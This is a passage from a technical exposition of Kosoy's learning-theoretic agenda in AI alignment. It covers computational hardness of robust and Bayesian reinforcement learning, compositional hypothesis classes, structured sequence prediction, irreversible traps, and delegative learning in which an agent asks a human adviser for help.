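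**A simplex of outcomes.** When the outcome is one of several events, such as the greenhouse roof being open or shut, the probability distributions over those events form a simplex. If the actions form a ball, the guaranteed reward can be a sum of absolute values of linear functions of the action. To maximise this sum, the planner has to find the best combination of plus and minus signs. With 50 terms there are $2^{50}$ combinations, and MAX-CUT translates into this problem too.

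**Trilinear constraints.** Kosoy and Pathak also keep both balls but let the action change the coefficients of the outcome in the equations. A chain of such equations can make the reward a cubic polynomial in the settings of the action. Maximizing it is as hard as finding the largest clique in a network, where a clique is a group of points all joined to one another. Here every hypothesis gives the same single average outcome for each action, so the adversary has no choice of average outcome, the learner has nothing to learn, and the difficulty comes entirely from planning. These constraints are still a special case of those in Kosoy's thesis, so a √T bound on regret doesn't imply that any fast algorithm achieves it.

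**Learning can be hard even when planning is easy.** Kosoy and Pathak show this with a hidden group of $k$ points out of $n$. The learner names $k$ points, and the outcome includes a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of points. Under the true hypothesis, that number is 1 for every pair inside the hidden group, and the adversary controls the rest. The reward is the average of the numbers for the pairs that the learner named. A planner that knows the hidden group can name it and be sure of a reward of 1.

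Suppose the adversary shows the same network in every round, with a 1 for each pair joined by a line and a 0 for each pair that isn't. The rules allow this if the hidden group is a clique in that network. To earn the full reward, the learner has to name a clique of $k$ points. With $n=100$ and $k=10$ there are about 17 trillion possible groups, and naming one that isn't a clique loses the learner at least $1/45$ per round. The password game was hard because the learner got no useful data. Here the learner has seen the entire network after the first round but lacks a fast way to search it.

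### What worst-case hardness proves

Each of these theorems states that if one polynomial-time learner met the regret condition for all problems in the family, then every problem in NP, the large class that includes MAX-CUT and the clique problem, would have a fast algorithm, possibly a randomised one. Like other NP-hardness results, the theorems concern the worst instances, so a learner might still do well on realistic problems, as heuristics often do.

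The hardness results also depend on how small a loss the learner must reach. In the MAX-CUT bandit with 1,000 lines, the guarantees of all the actions lie between $-1$ and $-0.999875$, so an agent that repeats any one action loses at most 125 in total over a million rounds. The hard part is telling the best split from one that cuts a single line fewer, because their guarantees differ by only about one ten-millionth. A learner with regret $100\sqrt T$ would need more than $10^{17}$ rounds before its average loss was that small. Setting $\gamma=1/(4\sqrt m)$ widens the differences, spreading the possible guarantees between $-1$ and about $-0.87$. Even then, an agent that sets each number to $-1$ or $1$ by tossing a coin cuts half the lines on average and loses at most about 0.07 per round. The theorems therefore rule out a fast algorithm whose average loss shrinks to zero at a reasonable rate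 in every such problem, but there might still be a fast algorithm for someone who can accept a small constant loss per round.

Kosoy and Pathak describe their linear case as at the boundary of what is tractable. The hardness results support this for the changes they tried. Another class might be tractable for a different reason. Its structure would have to keep planning easy, but the hidden-group example shows that easy planning is not enough. It's unknown whether the penalty method works for the robust MDPs of Appel and Kosoy, where an action can change what the agent faces next.

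## Can a fast learner also be general enough for the real world?

A robust bandit has no states to track, but an agent in the real world has too many to visit one by one. A room with 100 objects, each in one of two conditions, has $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, joint states. A planner that visited a trillion states per second would take 40 billion years to visit each of them once.

Some known learners don't depend on the number of states. In a linear MDP, the designer supplies $d$ features of every state and action, and each transition probability is a weighted sum of them:

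$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s')$$

The learner knows the features $\phi_i$ and only has to find out how they combine, so its time and data depend on $d$ instead of the number of states. Kernel MDPs replace the list of features with a measure of similarity between situations. This allows infinitely many features, as long as a few of them account for most of the variation.

A linear MDP can have an enormous number of states, but the formula limits its transition table to at most $d$ independent rows, so even simple dynamics can require a huge number of features. Suppose that none of the 100 objects ever changes. The next state is then always the present one, so every row of the table is independent of the others, and an exact description needs $2^{100}$ features.

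Giving a range for each probability instead of an exact value doesn't make the table smaller either. If the agent discounts future rewards at a fixed rate, planning with these ranges takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table still has rows for every state.

### The frugal universal prior

Kosoy's name for the missing ingredient is a frugal universal prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four requirements for it:

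1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that have simpler descriptions.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If there are no traps, a polynomial-time learner has a good regret bound, of the kind that Kosoy proposed in response to the password game.

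She thinks the learning requirement is probably strictly stronger than the planning requirement. The important change from the standard theory is that time may grow with the length of the description instead of the number of states. If each object in the room has its own small table, the whole description is a few thousand bits long.

One candidate is the Solomonoff prior with a limit on the running time of its programs, as in Schmidhuber's speed prior. It favours short programs and can describe almost anything. But a program that runs fast may be hard to plan for. Suppose a hypothesis contains a 600-digit number and gives a reward of 1 if the agent types two smaller numbers that multiply to it. The program can check an answer in microseconds, but the planner has to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a feasible time if the number is well chosen.

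Learning can also be infeasible when planning is trivial. Suppose the environment produces a stream of bits from a cipher with a secret 128-bit key, and the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. An agent that knew the key would earn 1 per step. With unlimited computing time, an agent without the key could predict each bit by majority vote among the keys that fit the bits so far. Each wrong prediction would eliminate at least half of the remaining keys, so the agent would make at most 128 mistakes. But a fast learner that did much better than guessing would have broken the cipher. If the cipher is secure, every fast learner loses about half the reward forever, so no regret bound of the required kind can hold for a class that contains such ciphers. In related work, researchers have connected the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, to the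 difficulty of finding the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit.

Kosoy suspects that time limits fail because they have nothing to do with how the language builds large programs out of small ones. A time limit restricts how long a program takes to run forwards, but a planner has to reason backwards from the outcome and a learner from the data. She therefore wants a language whose ways of combining parts keep planning and learning easy, which requires that the language be unable to describe a good cipher briefly.

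Other results show the limits of a compact language. Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* shows that some MDPs with short descriptions have no policy of a reasonable length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. For these MDPs, even a designer with unlimited time to find the best policy could not write it down in a usable form. Feng and Zhong's *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* shows that the model of the environment takes the least computation to represent, the optimal policy takes more, and the value of each action takes the most. A prior that favours simple models may therefore contain many hypotheses whose optimal policies are complicated.

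### Compositional polytope MDPs

Of the languages Kosoy proposes, compositional polytope MDPs come closest to meeting the planning requirement. She builds them by combining small MDPs without traps using two operations.

Two independent environments run side by side. Only one of them advances at each step, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards.

In a **time hierarchy**, a slow environment governs a fast one. Most steps move only the fast environment. Occasionally the slow one moves, and the agent's "action" there is its average behaviour in the fast environment since the last slow move.

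Suppose a greenhouse's soil is either dry or moist, and its plants are either healthy or sick. Watering dry soil makes it moist within the hour, and moist soil dries with probability 0.2 per hour whatever the controller does. Each watering costs 0.3. About once a month, the plants become healthy with probability $p$, the fraction of hours in which the soil was moist, and otherwise become sick. Healthy plants earn 1 per hour.

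The planner first asks which values of $p$ are possible. Over a long period, the soil must become moist as often as it becomes dry, so if $w$ is the fraction of hours with a useful watering, then

$$w=0.2\,p,\qquad w\le 1-p$$

and $p$ can be anything from 0 to 5/6. The cheapest way to achieve $p$ costs $0.3\times0.2\,p=0.06\,p$ per hour. The planner can now forget about hours and solve the monthly problem, with $p$ as its action. Raising $p$ by 0.1 costs 0.006 per hour this month and brings in 0.1 per hour next month, so the best choice is 5/6, with an average reward of about 0.78. A planner that looked only at the hourly problem would never water, because watering has a cost and no immediate benefit. Kosoy suggests that this operation is a natural way to formalise instrumental value, the value that something has only because it leads to something else.

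The long-run frequencies that an agent can achieve in a small MDP always form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and maximising a linear reward over a polytope is a standard problem with fast algorithms. A hundred independent greenhouses like this one have $4^{100}\approx1.6\times10^{60}$ joint states, but the planner only has to solve 200 small problems. In general, the time to find the best policy is polynomial in the length of the description, given some restrictions on the rewards. In this example, the restriction is that the lowest cost must be a linear function of $p$, which it is.

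Kosoy has published this argument only in outline. A description in the language picks out a family of MDPs rather than a single one, and the monthly plan is accurate in the limit where months are much longer than hours. The language also has an important weakness when parts interact. If the hundred greenhouses share one water tank, watering one affects the rest, so they are no longer independent parts. Kosoy's list of open problems includes adding more operations to the language and proving regret bounds for it, which nobody has done even for a learner with unlimited computing time.

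Outside the agenda, *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* studies how to build a task by joining smaller MDPs along shared parts. This is closer to what a shared tank needs, but the theory covers how to represent tasks and leaves open how fast an agent can solve the combined one.

### String machines, infra-Bayesian logic and regular decision processes

String machines describe an environment as a diagram of boxes connected by wires. Each box is a transducer, a simple machine that reads its input one piece at a time, changes its internal state and writes output for other boxes. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024) motivates this approach with a limitation of existing methods for learning automata, which take time that grows with the number of states. That number can be exponentially larger than the length of the description. For example, the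 rule "the 40th symbol from the end is a 1" takes one line to write, but the smallest deterministic automaton that checks it has $2^{40}$ states, because it has to remember the last 40 symbols.

*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* came out of a project that Kosoy mentored at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Its main results concern how long a string machine takes to run. If every transducer has finitely many states, the total material a fixed machine processes grows at most in proportion to its input. That total can become very large in machines with many transducers, since 50 in a row that each double their input turn one symbol into about $10^{15}$. The paper proves that growth stays polynomial if the number of such multiplications grows only logarithmically with the number of transducers. A machine with 1,000 transducers could then contain about ten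 doublings, which multiply the input by 1,024.

Finite-state machines of this kind are fast but limited in what they can compute. They can't recognise palindromes by writing a string backwards and comparing the two copies symbol by symbol, because reading the copies together gives a finite-state machine no more information than reading each one separately. The full framework also allows a string machine to build another one and run it. This makes the framework powerful enough to construct any computer program, but a short description then no longer limits the running time.

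These theorems do not cover planning or learning. For ordinary automata, a good learning method exists if the learner can run the unknown automaton on inputs of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. When the task is to predict outputs, every wrong prediction is a counterexample, so the number of mistakes is polynomial in the number of states. Kosoy wants a version in which the number of mistakes is polynomial in the length of the string-machine description.

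Infra-Bayesian logic is less developed. In ordinary logic, a statement such as "the door is open" corresponds to the set of situations where it is true. Kosoy's logic replaces these sets with infradistributions, which makes it a natural way to describe environments whose transitions come with sets of probabilities. But the higher-order version, which can make statements about statements, still has no complete definition because of technical difficulties. The first-order version is fully defined but seems less suited to describing environments for reinforcement learning. There are hints that the simplest version, which only joins statements with words such as "and" and "or", is easier to compute with than its classical counterpart, where deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-hard, but Kosoy says this is still unclear.

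The difficulty of learning a regular decision process still depends on the number of states. A finite automaton summarises the history, and the learner has to discover both the automaton and its transition probabilities. Ronca and De Giacomo's algorithm still assumes that random actions reach every state with high probability, which isn't true of the 40-bit lock.

### Predictions that leave something open

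Kosoy has recently worked on prediction, which is simpler than reinforcement learning because the learner doesn't act. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists compositional learning theory as one of her group's main subjects. This theory would explain how a learner can use the fact that real-world regularities are built from parts to learn with exponentially less data and computing time. Kosoy regards predicting a deterministic sequence as a relatively easy place to start, and this led her to a new form of online learning, in which the learner makes predictions one at a time and sees the outcome after each.

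Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, lets a hypothesis allow several outcomes. A hypothesis about a car at rest, for instance, says that the car may stay where it is or accelerate up to some limit, without predicting what the driver will do. This is a credal set without probabilities. A rule about one part of the world can be exact while the rest stays open, which is useful if one wants to combine rules. In each round, the learner sees a situation $x$, names a set $\alpha$ of possible outcomes, and then sees the outcome $y$. With $h^*$ as the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct if

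$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x)$$

If a learner names too few outcomes, $y$ may not be among them. If it names too many, it includes at least one that the true hypothesis rules out, which also counts as a mistake, even though the learner may never find out.

Suppose there is an endless row of lamps. Exactly one is always on, and an adversary chooses whether the others are on or off. In each round, someone points at a lamp and the learner predicts whether it is on. If the learner always answers "on or off", it makes a mistake every time someone points at the lamp that is always on, but if it answers "on" too soon, it makes a mistake whenever one of the other lamps turns out to be off.

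A good compromise is to name both outcomes the first $c$ times that each lamp comes up, and to say only "on" after that if the lamp has never been off. The special lamp causes at most $c$ mistakes. Any other lamp can cause one mistake, after which the learner knows that it is ordinary, and the adversary must use up more than $c$ rounds on each such lamp. Over $N$ rounds the total is below

$$c+\frac{N}{c}$$

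which is smallest at $c=\sqrt N$. In 10,000 rounds the learner makes at most 200 mistakes.

By Kosoy's main theorem, every hypothesis class with finitely many outcomes falls into one of three groups. The best possible number of mistakes stays bounded forever, grows like $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, or is $N$, a mistake in every round. In ordinary online learning, only the first and last can happen. The version published at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Kosoy (2026), states the result in terms of two numbers. The Littlestone dimension $\mathrm{L}$ is the number of mistakes an adversary could force if the learner saw the whole set $h^*(x)$ after each round. The ambiguous Littlestone dimension $\mathrm{AL}$ is the number it can force when the learner sees only $y$. Mistakes stay bounded when both numbers are finite and grow like $\sqrt N$ when only $\mathrm{L}$ is, as with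 the lamps, where $\mathrm{L}$ is 1 and $\mathrm{AL}$ is infinite.

The learners in the proofs need little data but a lot of computing time. One of them gives every hypothesis a weight and names the outcomes with enough weight behind them. For a finite class $H$ with a fixed set of outcomes, it makes on the order of $\sqrt{N\log|H|}$ mistakes in $N$ rounds. If each hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down, this is about 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds, ignoring constants. But there are $2^{100}$ hypotheses, and the algorithm goes through all the surviving ones in every round. The learner that achieves the exact optimum also compares every possible set of outcomes, 1,024 of them if there are ten outcomes, and solves a difficult combinatorial problem for each. Kosoy proves no bound on running time. The theorems also assume that the true hypothesis is in the class, and she reports that her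 early attempts to remove this assumption suggest the classical methods won't work.

### Fast predictors for highly structured sequences

Fast learners came with a series of papers in 2026. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) looks for predictors that are fast, have a proved limit on their mistakes, and eventually become almost perfect on a rich class of sequences. Earlier methods usually lacked one of these. For example, context-tree weighting meets the first two requirements, but among sequences with no randomness it often handles only repeating ones.

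Kosoy's sequences have a short description of a particular kind, a straight-line program. This is a list of rules that each build a string by joining shorter ones, with no loops. Take the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110100110010110. Each stage consists of the previous stage followed by its opposite, with 0 and 1 exchanged. A program can therefore store two strings of each length, $A_k$ and its opposite $B_k$, and use the rules

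$$A_{k+1}=A_kB_k,\qquad B_{k+1}=B_kA_k$$

Thirty-nine such rules produce the first $2^{20}$ symbols, about a million.

A simple predictor for sequences like this stores the pairs of symbols that have occurred, then pairs of those pairs, and so on. To predict the next symbol, it looks for stored blocks that begin the same way as the current one. It tries longer and longer blocks until none fits, then takes a vote among the last candidates. After 16 symbols of Thue–Morse, its dictionary contains two blocks of each length up to 8 and one block of length 16. That block begins with 0, so it wrongly predicts 0 as the next symbol. It can go wrong once more when the new block is half complete, because the second half has not followed the first before. The rest of the block is familiar, so it makes at most two mistakes each time the sequence doubles in length. That is at most 40 mistakes in the first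 million symbols, with a dictionary of about 40 entries.

This predictor needs to know that the blocks double in length, and it can do badly if they triple. Kosoy's other algorithm has no such parameter. It uses LZ77, a compression method that describes each new stretch of text as a copy of an earlier one. If the shortest straight-line program has size $m$ and the sequence has length $n$, the algorithm's mistakes and memory are both at most of order $m\log n$. For highly compressible sequences, its total running time is nearly proportional to $n$ and its mistakes are of order $(\log n)^2$, which is about 400 for a million symbols, ignoring constants. Kosoy compares this with a 1992 predictor by Feder and colleagues that uses another compression method. That predictor is guaranteed to make at most about 220,000 more mistakes than a simpler type of predictor on a million symbols.

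Since the predictor is fast, its guarantee also implies that these sequences exclude the output of secure ciphers. If a cipher's output had a short straight-line program, the predictor would soon predict it, and the cipher would not be secure. Time-limited programs can generate the output of secure ciphers, so no fast predictor can learn every sequence they produce.

The later papers enlarge the class. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, turns to patterns that appear when one reads a sequence at regular intervals, such as every second or every fourth symbol. One can describe a sequence by equations that fix a symbol or say that the symbols at one set of regularly spaced positions equal those at another. For example, five equations are enough for a sequence of any length:

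$$x_0=0,\quad x_2=1,\quad x_{4i+4}=x_{4i},\quad x_{4i+6}=x_{4i+2},\quad x_{2i+1}=x_i$$

The sequence begins 00100110. A polynomial-time predictor makes on the order of the number of equations times $\log n$ mistakes, but Kosoy has no useful bound on how much memory it uses.

*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) recovers the efficiency by restricting the patterns. Its rules interleave strings instead of joining them, so 000 and 111 give 010101 rather than 000111. All the rules at one level must interleave the same number of strings, and that number must come from a fixed list. For suitable sequences, the predictor runs in nearly linear time with very little memory, but its memory use grows exponentially with the length of the list. Kosoy leaves open whether this loss of generality is unavoidable or a weakness of her methods.

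All of these predictors have trouble with noise. If one symbol in the million-symbol Thue–Morse sequence is wrong, the straight-line program needs about 20 extra rules, one for each level above the error, and the limit on mistakes rises by about $20\times20=400$ before constants. With errors in 1% of the symbols, the limit exceeds the length of the sequence, so it guarantees nothing, although a predictor that knew the underlying sequence would be wrong only 1% of the time. Kosoy describes the deterministic setting as a toy model and expects that any decent predictor of text would have to handle random processes.

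The table shows what has been proved. "Few data" means that the bound on regret or mistakes grows more slowly than time and doesn't depend on an exponentially large number of states.

| Hypotheses | Fast planning | Learning from few data | Fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPs with few states | Yes | Yes, without traps | Yes, without traps |
| Linear and kernel MDPs | Yes, with suitable features | Yes, without traps | Yes, without traps |
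| Robust MDPs with few states | Yes, for intervals | Yes | Only if the learner sees the adversary's move |
| Time-limited programs | No, if factoring is hard | Only for prediction | No, if secure ciphers exist |
| Compositional polytope MDPs | Yes, in outline | Open | Open |
| String machines | Open | Open | Open |
| Infra-Bayesian logic | Open | Open | Open |
| Regular decision processes with few states | Yes | Yes, if random actions reach every state | Yes, on the same assumption |
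| Ambiguous online learning | No actions to plan | Yes, if $\mathrm{L}$ is finite | Not proved |
| Sequences with short straight-line programs | No actions to plan | Yes | Yes |
| Sequences with few equations | No actions to plan | Yes | Yes, but memory may be large |

The sequence predictors come closest to a frugal prior, since they favour short descriptions and are both fast and reliable. But a predictor, unlike an agent, sees the next symbol whatever it guesses. Kosoy connects her ambiguous setting to more limited feedback through apple tasting, a problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only if it tastes it. She proves that, after a suitable translation, the best possible number of mistakes is the same in both settings. Choosing long sequences of actions is harder. If someone types random digits into the password terminal, a predictor that always expects it to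 stay shut will almost never be wrong, but it won't learn the password.

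## What happens when mistakes cannot be undone?

A learner at the password terminal loses time on wrong guesses but can always try again. The real world also contains traps, which are irreversible transitions. With traps, no learner can have a useful regret bound for every environment, and even the weaker goal of doing well on average over the prior can take too much computation.

### Two environments that no learner can handle

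Suppose an agent's first action decides everything. In environment 1, action A leads forever to a reward of 0 per step and action B to a reward of 1 per step. In environment 2 it is the other way round. Nothing that the agent sees beforehand tells it which environment it is in, so all that matters about its policy is the probability $q$ of choosing A. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret in the two environments is

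$$R_1(T)=qT,\qquad R_2(T)=(1-q)T$$

| Policy | Regret in environment 1 after a million steps | Regret in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Toss a coin | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The two regrets always add up to $T$, so one of them is at least $T/2$. Any bound that covers both environments must therefore grow in proportion to time. More data or a faster computer would not help, because the irreversible mistake happens at the first step.

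Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. Most theorists avoid the problem of traps in one of two ways. Some assume that there are none, as Jaksch and colleagues do by assuming a finite diameter. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the environment to its starting state after each episode or compare the agent with the best possible performance from the state in which the episode began. Under the second rule, an agent that destroys a spaceship in its first episode has no regret in later ones, because no policy could do better with the wrecked ship.

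Standard learners tend to fall into traps. Suppose a machine has a lever that the agent has never pulled, and pulling it destroys the machine. The agent assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that the lever doubles the machine's output, and normal operation gives it no evidence about what the lever does. An optimistic learner like UCRL2 pulls the lever as long as the good hypothesis remains plausible. A learner that uses Thompson sampling pulls it with 1% probability on each draw, so it has a 95% chance of destroying the machine within 300 draws.

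Some environments with traps are still learnable. If a sign beside the two actions tells the agent which environment it is in, the agent can read the sign before choosing. But deciding whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard.

### Why the Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute

A designer can still ask for the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest average reward over the prior, which makes sense with or without traps. If environment 2 has a prior weight of 0.7, the Bayes-optimal agent chooses A and accepts a 30% chance of ruin.

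Without traps, Thompson sampling comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in polynomial time if the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy asked whether any fast algorithm can do the same with traps. The hardness results she knew of covered only exact optimality with stochastic hypotheses. An answer on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer science largely settled the question by showing that the problem is NP-hard even when every hypothesis is deterministic, and so is approximating the best value to within an error of order 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses.

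The difficulty shows up when an agent must pass through a corridor of stages, pulling one of two levers at each. The agent has a list of equally likely hypotheses, each corresponding to a point in a network. Every pair of points not joined by a line has its own stage, with one lever for each point. A lever is fatal if its point's hypothesis is true, and harmless otherwise. If the agent reaches the end, it earns 1 per step forever, and if it pulls a fatal lever, it earns 0 forever.

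Suppose there are four points, where points 1, 2 and 3 are all joined to one another and point 4 is joined only to 3. There are two stages, one for points 1 and 4 and one for points 2 and 4. An agent that pulls lever 4 both times dies only if hypothesis 4 is true, so it survives with probability 3/4. If it pulls levers 1 and 2 instead, it survives with probability 1/2.

In general, the agent survives under exactly the hypotheses whose levers it never pulls. The points for those hypotheses form a clique, because the agent had to pull one lever of every unjoined pair. Finding the best plan therefore means finding the largest clique, which is NP-hard. With 100 points there are only 100 hypotheses and at most 4,952 states. Planning for a single known hypothesis is trivial, because the agent only has to avoid one lever. Each additional point in the clique raises the chance of survival by 1/100,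 which is why the limit on accuracy depends on the number of hypotheses.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the problem as hard "even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses", where "small" means that the number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Planning is easy for a handful of deterministic hypotheses because the agent needs to remember only its state and which hypotheses its observations have ruled out. With 10 hypotheses and 1,000 states, there are about a million situations to consider, but with 100 hypotheses there could be $10^{33}$.

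An approximate planner might still be good enough. For MAX-CUT, for example, a fast algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible cut, and a well-known conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee more. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes looking for a similar result for Bayesian planning. The corridor rules out any fixed percentage for priors in general. For any exponent $c$ below 1, it is NP-hard to find a clique of at least $1/n^{c}$ of the largest size in every network of $n$ points. An agent that trusts one hypothesis already achieves $1/n$ of the best chance of survival, and no fast planner can guarantee much more. It is an open question what ratio is possible for more natural priors.

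Kosoy also asks whether the problem is "NP-easy", meaning that a fast solver for problems in NP would be enough to solve it. If it is not, she thinks an exact answer about ratios is much less likely. The problem is NP-easy when the hypotheses are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed and moderate, because every surprise eliminates at least one hypothesis. A plan for 100 hypotheses therefore branches at most 99 times, and a computer can check it quickly. If the hypotheses involve chance, a complete plan may need an entry for every sequence of random events.

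Results are similar for a related problem, planning in a multi-environment POMDP. The planner sees only part of the state, doesn't know which of several environments it is in, and must do well in the worst of them rather than on average. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that planning over a limited number of steps is NP-complete when all the environments are deterministic. For the general case, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory, and another that can take exponential time but did better on practical benchmarks.

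Ordinary problems can also be much easier than the corridor. Brunskill reports in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that one can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently for many problems with a finite list of possible worlds. In her experiments, it did substantially better than a leading algorithm with a proven guarantee. These results don't give a designer a guarantee in advance, but they suggest that problems in practice can be easier than the worst case.

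### Asking an adviser

Delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent one extra action, which is to let an adviser make the next move. The agent sees what the adviser did and what happened. Kosoy assumes that the adviser is "$\epsilon$-sane", which means two things:

1. The adviser never enters a trap.
2. In every state, the adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

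The adviser may be mediocre. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it could choose badly nine times out of ten, as long as its bad choices are recoverable.

Each of the agent's $N$ hypotheses describes both the environment and the adviser's habits. The algorithm works like this:

1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts that hypothesis's best policy.
2. Before each move, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of making that move. If so, the move is safe and the agent makes it. Otherwise the agent delegates.
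3. It updates the weights and discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If the hypothesis it was following is among them, it makes only moves that pass the safety check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

In the two-environment example, a sane adviser always chooses B in environment 1 and A in environment 2, so the agent delegates once, reaches the good state and has no regret. In the corridor, the agent delegates whenever both hypotheses of a pair are still possible, and the adviser's choice eliminates one of them. As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, it reaches the end, even if the best plan without an adviser would almost certainly have killed it.

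Kosoy measures time by a discount factor $\gamma$. A reward $n$ steps away counts $\gamma^n$ as much as an immediate one, so the agent effectively plans over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and regret measured as an average loss per step, the bound for every hypothesis in the list is

$$\mathrm{Reg}\;<\;C\left(N^{6}\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

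where $C$ is an unspecified constant, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ is roughly the number of steps' reward that a recoverable mistake can cost. The bound requires $\gamma$ to be close enough to 1. Total regret then grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. Over a trillion steps, these rates alone give an average loss of 0.001 and about 1,000 delegations.

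The number of delegations stays low because the agent only delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do. Each answer is informative, so the agent can only learn a limited amount before it knows which hypothesis is true. With 10 hypotheses, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the expected number of delegations is on the order of 2,300.

Running the algorithm takes little computation, because it solves one ordinary planning problem per hypothesis in advance and then goes through the list of hypotheses a few times per step. The problem is how much data it requires. With 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\bar t=10$ and $C=1$, the bound only becomes informative for horizons above about 300 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed 600 trillion steps. *Entropic Regret I* acknowledges that the bound grows as a power of the number of hypotheses, whereas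 a generally intelligent agent should find patterns by favouring simple hypotheses. It begins to fix this, but its own new bound is for deterministic MDPs without traps. The bound in *Dimensional regret without resets* also assumes there are no traps, requiring that under every hypothesis an agent can earn the same long-run reward from any state.

The bound also allows a small chance of disaster. Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks, since otherwise one absurd hypothesis could make it delegate forever. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to about $\eta N$. A regret of 0.01 could mean a 1% loss at every step or a 1% chance of losing everything on the first day.

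In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 10,000 rounds has about a 0.005% chance of surviving them all. The total loss must therefore shrink to zero, not just the average loss per round.

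Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, where mistakes are harmless, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Under the basic rule described in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and asks otherwise. In this setting the agent never sees a reward, only the mentor's answers, and it aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

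### Does the adviser have the hard part of the job?

Critics object that the adviser does the difficult part, because the proof that the agent avoids traps assumes that the adviser always avoids them. Human advisers make fatal mistakes. The agent and the adviser must also be able to take the same actions, which is easy if both type on the same keyboard and much harder if a robot and a person are working in a kitchen.

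Kosoy replies that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, as the two environments show. People already have that knowledge for any task they can do, so the question is how to transfer it to the AI. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, which is a reason to involve a person in the AI's learning. In later discussions she accepted that her schemes rely on people having convenient properties, and described her method as starting with strong assumptions and then weakening them. An earlier scheme required the person's most probable action to be the best one, while delegative reinforcement learning requires only that the person sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. In a later proposal, the person repeatedly estimates how likely they are to succeed or fail without further help, and the AI learns from those estimates.

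The agent can also do better than its adviser. If the adviser picks the best action 10% of the time, it picks the best action 20 times in a row with probability $10^{-20}$, while the agent can learn to do so every time. This makes the reply convincing for surgery, where surgeons already know what would kill the patient. It is less convincing for the AI that Kosoy ultimately wants, which would defend people against a superhuman adversary. Nobody knows which moves are fatal there, and the adversary may try to mislead the adviser.

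### Starting from actions known to be safe

An agent without an adviser could start with a set of actions that its designers know to be safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that exploring these may reveal other safe actions, and that exploring those may reveal more. This approach is called Expanding Safety Envelope.

Suppose the greenhouse controller knows that a short watering is harmless, but that a long one would permanently rot the roots in soil that drains badly. The controller waters briefly and measures how quickly the soil dries. If the soil drains well, the controller adds long waterings to its set of safe actions. It can then try a fertiliser that is safe only if a long watering can flush the soil afterwards. The agent's benchmark is the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way, so the benchmark leaves out rewards that the agent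 could never safely reach.

The basic version is computationally feasible when the prior is a short list of small MDPs and each hypothesis comes with a list of its safe actions. The program works out where an agent that takes only known safe actions could end up, adds the actions the agent would then know to be safe, and repeats. This takes time polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses. No fast method is known for finding the most probable set of hypotheses on which the procedure works.

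The approach does not help in the corridor, where either of the first two levers may be fatal. It also has trouble with rich priors, under which no action is certainly safe. A prior that contains every simple program includes one in which the next watering destroys the greenhouse, and however many waterings pass safely, another program sets the destruction later. The agent would have to ignore hypotheses with small enough weights, and Kosoy expects that any guarantee of optimality for an agent that takes such risks would be intractable. She suggests, but has not proved, a weaker guarantee that applies whenever the agent's beliefs come close to a prior under which it can discover safe actions.

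Cautious exploration might also help where mistakes can be undone but only slowly. If one room takes 10,000 steps to leave, the environment's diameter is at least 10,000 and the usual regret bounds are weak, even if the agent could learn from safer evidence never to enter the room.

### Learning about computations

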